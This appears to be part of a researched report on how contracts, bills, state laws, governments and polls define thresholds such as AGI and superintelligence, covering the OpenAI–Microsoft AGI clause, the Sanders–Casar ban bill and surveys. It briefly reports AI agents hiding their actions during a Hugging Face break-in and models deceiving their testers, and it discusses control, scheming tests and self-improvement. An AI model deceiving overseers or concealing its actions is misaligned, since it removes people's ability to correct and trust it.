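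M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medalists about understanding but finds it strange to blame machines for producing results when universities have spent decades rewarding people for doing the same. Postdocs get jobs based on their publication lists. If understanding is the goal, universities could start by hiring and promoting people for good explanations. That wouldn't require AI companies to do anything, and it would help whether or not machines had surpassed every mathematician.

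Gowers remembers trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He began with the case of cubes, unaware that Euler had proved it more than 200 years earlier. By playing with the gaps between successive cubes, he discovered a pattern that he later met at school, and he understood it much better for having found it himself. Euler's proof hadn't taken that away from him, and a machine's proof wouldn't have either, though it could have ended his hope of being the first to prove the whole theorem.

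## The threshold in contracts, laws and public opinion

If a contract ends or an act becomes a crime when AI reaches human level, a judge may have to rule on whether it has, even if experts still disagree. OpenAI and Microsoft used such a threshold in their contract for almost seven years before replacing it with fixed dates, and two members of Congress now want to write one into criminal law.

### How OpenAI and Microsoft gave up on a definition

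When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once AGI existed. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified*, this condition was vague and OpenAI alone could declare it met. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a financial reason to dispute the declaration.

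A 2023 agreement reportedly made the trigger more precise. OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The news site The Information reported this in December 2024, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors.

This test made sense as protection for the investors, because they would lose their rights only after OpenAI could pay them in full. It did not work as a test of intelligence, because OpenAI might have earned $100 billion from a popular chatbot well below human level, or built a machine that outperformed every scientist and made no money from it. The test was also less precise than it looked, since judging the *ability* to generate profits meant predicting future sales, and the two companies could have disagreed about that too.

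In October 2025 OpenAI announced a new agreement with Microsoft under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI could no longer decide the matter itself. The agreement also made less depend on the panel's decision. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, though those rights would be exclusive only until AGI. Until then, Microsoft would also remain the only cloud provider through which programmers could connect their software to OpenAI's models. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

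The companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, but they did not publish it. If it was still the profit test, the panel would have had to assess finances more than cognitive abilities.

On April 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the AGI clause. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate reason for the new talks was OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon's cloud service, so the change doesn't prove that the clause was unworkable. But when the companies renegotiated, they chose dates and a cap, which any court can apply. In July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership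 Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported another revision, though Microsoft had already given up exclusivity in April.

By the time Brockman said in September that AGI had arrived, the claim no longer affected what either company owed the other.

### Two proposals to stop before superintelligence

In October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a ban on developing systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Sanders's Senate office (2026) quotes both conditions in a draft bill on data centers.

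More than 100,000 people have signed the Statement, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. Agreement across such political differences was easier because the Statement leaves out three things a legislature would have to settle: who would enforce the ban, how scientists would establish a consensus, and how much public support is enough.

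The first condition would also be hard to meet, because researchers would have to agree that a kind of machine was safe before anyone was allowed to build one. They could study weaker systems, but one of their main disagreements is whether safety methods that work on those will still work on much stronger ones. The ban might therefore last a very long time, which many of the signatories would presumably welcome.

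Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would stop earlier. In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he describes full AGI as combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Systems with one or two of these properties can be very useful. AlphaFold is superhuman at predicting protein shapes but has little generality or autonomy, and a chatbot that answers questions may be general and intelligent but has little autonomy. Aguirre wants companies to build such tools and governments to block systems that are strong in all three properties.

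Aguirre proposes caps on computing power so that no one has to recognize that combination in a finished system. No one could train a model with more than 10^27 operations or run one at more than 10^20 operations a second. The second limit is roughly the combined top speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip of 2023. The caps are easy to state, and inspectors can count chips. But the agents of late 2026 already work for hours without supervision on many kinds of task, so companies may have come close to the combination he wanted to prevent before any government adopted his caps.

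### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They introduced it on September 23. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a bill in Britain has the same aim.

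The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause development of other advanced AI until safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to write and enforce those rules. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The definition also covers AI that "has sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", even if its abilities are narrow.

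*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, sets a lower standard, which covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that can easily be modified to do so.

| Text | Which people | How many tasks | By what margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significant |
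| Sponsors' press release | "Human" performance | Most domains | Any |
| Sponsors' summary | "Human" performance | A broad range | None, since matching is enough |

A model that does as well as a typical adult at a broad range of office and school tasks would be illegal under the summary's definition, which describes what most researchers call AGI. It would be legal under the press release's definition until it outperformed humans in most domains, and the Statement's signatories would not count it as superintelligence. The wording about easy modification could matter as much as the capability level, because a change of harness can raise a model's scores as sharply as it did Astra's on ARC-AGI-3. The same model could therefore be legal in one company's software and illegal in another's.

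The bill doesn't rely on these definitions alone. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it also covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of the six listed traits. They include the capacity to:

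- "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

The third, fourth and fifth of these come from Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

### Would the bill outlaw existing AI?

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that it would, citing the sponsors' own press release. In it, they write that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are listed traits. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was contributing to the research. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but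 Reason points out that automating research is enough to qualify.

This reading of the text seems right, and the trait of deceiving humans further supports it. Today's models sometimes deceive the people who test them, so if "capacity" means that a system has ever done something, nearly every advanced chatbot would qualify.

The sponsors may not regard this as a mistake. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. Sanders thinks it is irresponsible to let companies make more powerful products when their own leaders admit to losing control. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the sponsors' first announcement cited the break-in at Hugging Face, during which OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they were doing. If that incident is the reason for the law, it would be strange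 for the law not to cover those agents. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so companies might be able to keep selling existing models in a weakened form. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

Reason's more general complaint is that the bill punishes what a system could do and not any harm it has done. That complaint would apply equally to the laws on nuclear weapons, to which the sponsors compare their penalties. A stronger objection is that people need to know in advance what is illegal. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose the right to operate. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* confirms that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations. An engineer can find out how much uranium she has more easily than she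 can find out whether a half-trained model has a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. She may discover that the model can deceive people only after she has broken the law by developing it.

Some of the people the bill would restrict support it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach. The bill is still in committee and unlikely to pass this Congress.

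Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" that he thinks some Republicans might support. It would ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. This would not involve comparing AI with humans, but Congress would have to define recursive self-improvement, which is mentioned once in the larger bill and not defined. AI companies already use AI throughout their research, so a workable ban would have to specify how much human involvement is enough.

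### Computing power, revenue and dangerous capabilities

The American states that have passed laws on advanced AI do not use human-level ability as a threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would take nine to ten months to perform that many. The heaviest duties fall on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

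New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same revenue figure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the developers it covers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California allows 15 days for most reports.

A developer can estimate its computing power before training starts and look up its revenue, so it knows whether it meets the thresholds. Neither number measures danger, though, and the computing threshold becomes less useful each year. If the computing power needed for the same result keeps falling by two-thirds each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after three years a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations with about 4 × 10^24, well below the threshold. Regulators could lower the threshold each year, but it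 would then cover many ordinary models too. The revenue condition spares start-ups and universities the paperwork, but it misses a small company with one very dangerous model.

AI companies' own safety frameworks use a third kind of trigger, specific dangerous capabilities. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. This trigger can apply to a model that is far below human level at most things, and the company doesn't need to prove the danger first. But it depends on good tests, and the company that sells the model usually runs them.

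Some capability thresholds still depend on a comparison with humans. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which a model reaches when it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. A model would reach the "Critical" level if it were a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it cut the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it took in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months. OpenAI could measure this acceleration without deciding whether its agents were better than people, but only after it had happened.

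| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Human or superhuman level | Broad ability, however the developer produced it | Narrow systems that are dangerous, unless the law adds them separately |
| Computing power | Very large models, before training begins | Efficient smaller models, and gains from a better harness |
| Revenue | Companies that can afford to comply | Small developers and free models |
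| Dangerous capability | Known dangers at any general level | Dangers that nobody tested for or that a model conceals |
| Reported incident | Harm that has already happened | Harm that comes too fast to correct |

Lawmakers can combine these, for example by using computing power to decide which models need testing and the test results to decide what developers may do with them. A federal bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal roughly does this. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* explains that developers of the most advanced systems would have to disclose their data, weights and architecture to a government program before deployment. The program would test for loss of control, usefulness in making weapons, and scheming. MIRI, a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, supports the bill partly because officials would learn what the companies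 have built.

### What governments said in late 2026

Heads of government spoke mostly about control. On November 30, 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction, in a speech the UK Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That threshold depends on who directs the research, so AI could reach human level without crossing it. Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial uses.

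Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither government said how it would check compliance. "Control" could mean that a person approves each action, that someone can switch the system off, or only that a government owns it. Governments can agree on the word more easily than on a level of intelligence, partly because each can choose its own meaning. The US Treasury secretary made a more specific claim, that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI (Voice of America, 2026), but no written statement from the talks included it.

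Trump has made the word "superintelligence" harder to use by applying it to AI in general, which includes software as simple as a spam filter. He told the UN General Assembly in September that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake and that US government documents would use "super intelligence" instead. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he seemed unaware that the term already had a meaning. He also promised to encourage superintelligence and not rein it in, and Roll Call quotes him saying that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". A statute can define its own terms, so the change wouldn't affect how a court read the Sanders–Casar bill. But a diplomat who reads that Washington wants talks on "super intelligence" can't tell whether the subject is machines that surpass humanity or the software on a drone.

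### What polls on superhuman AI measure

"Strong public buy-in" is one of the Statement's two conditions, so its supporters need to know what the public thinks. The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey shortly before publishing the Statement. Control AI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, have each hired the polling company YouGov. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, sponsored Gallup's poll.

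| Sponsor and date | Sample | What people chose or supported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, September 2023 | 1,118 American voters | Regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence | 63% yes, 16% no, 21% unsure |
| Control AI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | A ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% yes |
| Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80%, against 9% for developing AI as fast as possible |
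| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or none ever | 64%, against 5% for developing it as fast as possible |

The 64% figure combines two answers, so it counts someone who expects a proof of safety next year and wants superhuman AI soon afterward together with someone who never wants it. The question also encourages cautious answers, because few people would say that a dangerous-sounding machine should be built before it is proven safe. Sampling error for a survey of this size is only about two percentage points, so combining the answers creates much more uncertainty than sampling does.

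Wording probably doesn't explain the whole majority. The British question included no safety condition and the 2023 American question asked about prevention, yet the results are within four points of each other. But all three sponsors want limits on AI, and the polls come from different years and two countries. To measure the effect of wording, a pollster would have to ask randomly chosen halves of one sample different versions of the question, as Grace and colleagues did when asking about HLMI.

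Asking about rivalry with other countries instead of safety would probably change poll results more than replacing "superhuman" with "smarter than humans". In Gallup's poll, about four in five Americans supported safety rules even if they slowed AI development, and about as many thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people must therefore hold both views, and a campaigner on either side could report a large majority by quoting only one of the questions.

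All four polls also predate the break-ins and mathematical proofs of 2026, which may have changed opinions in either direction. None of their questions mentions the drawbacks of a ban. A voter who wants to prevent superintelligence may feel differently about a law that, according to Reason, would take away the AI she already uses at work.
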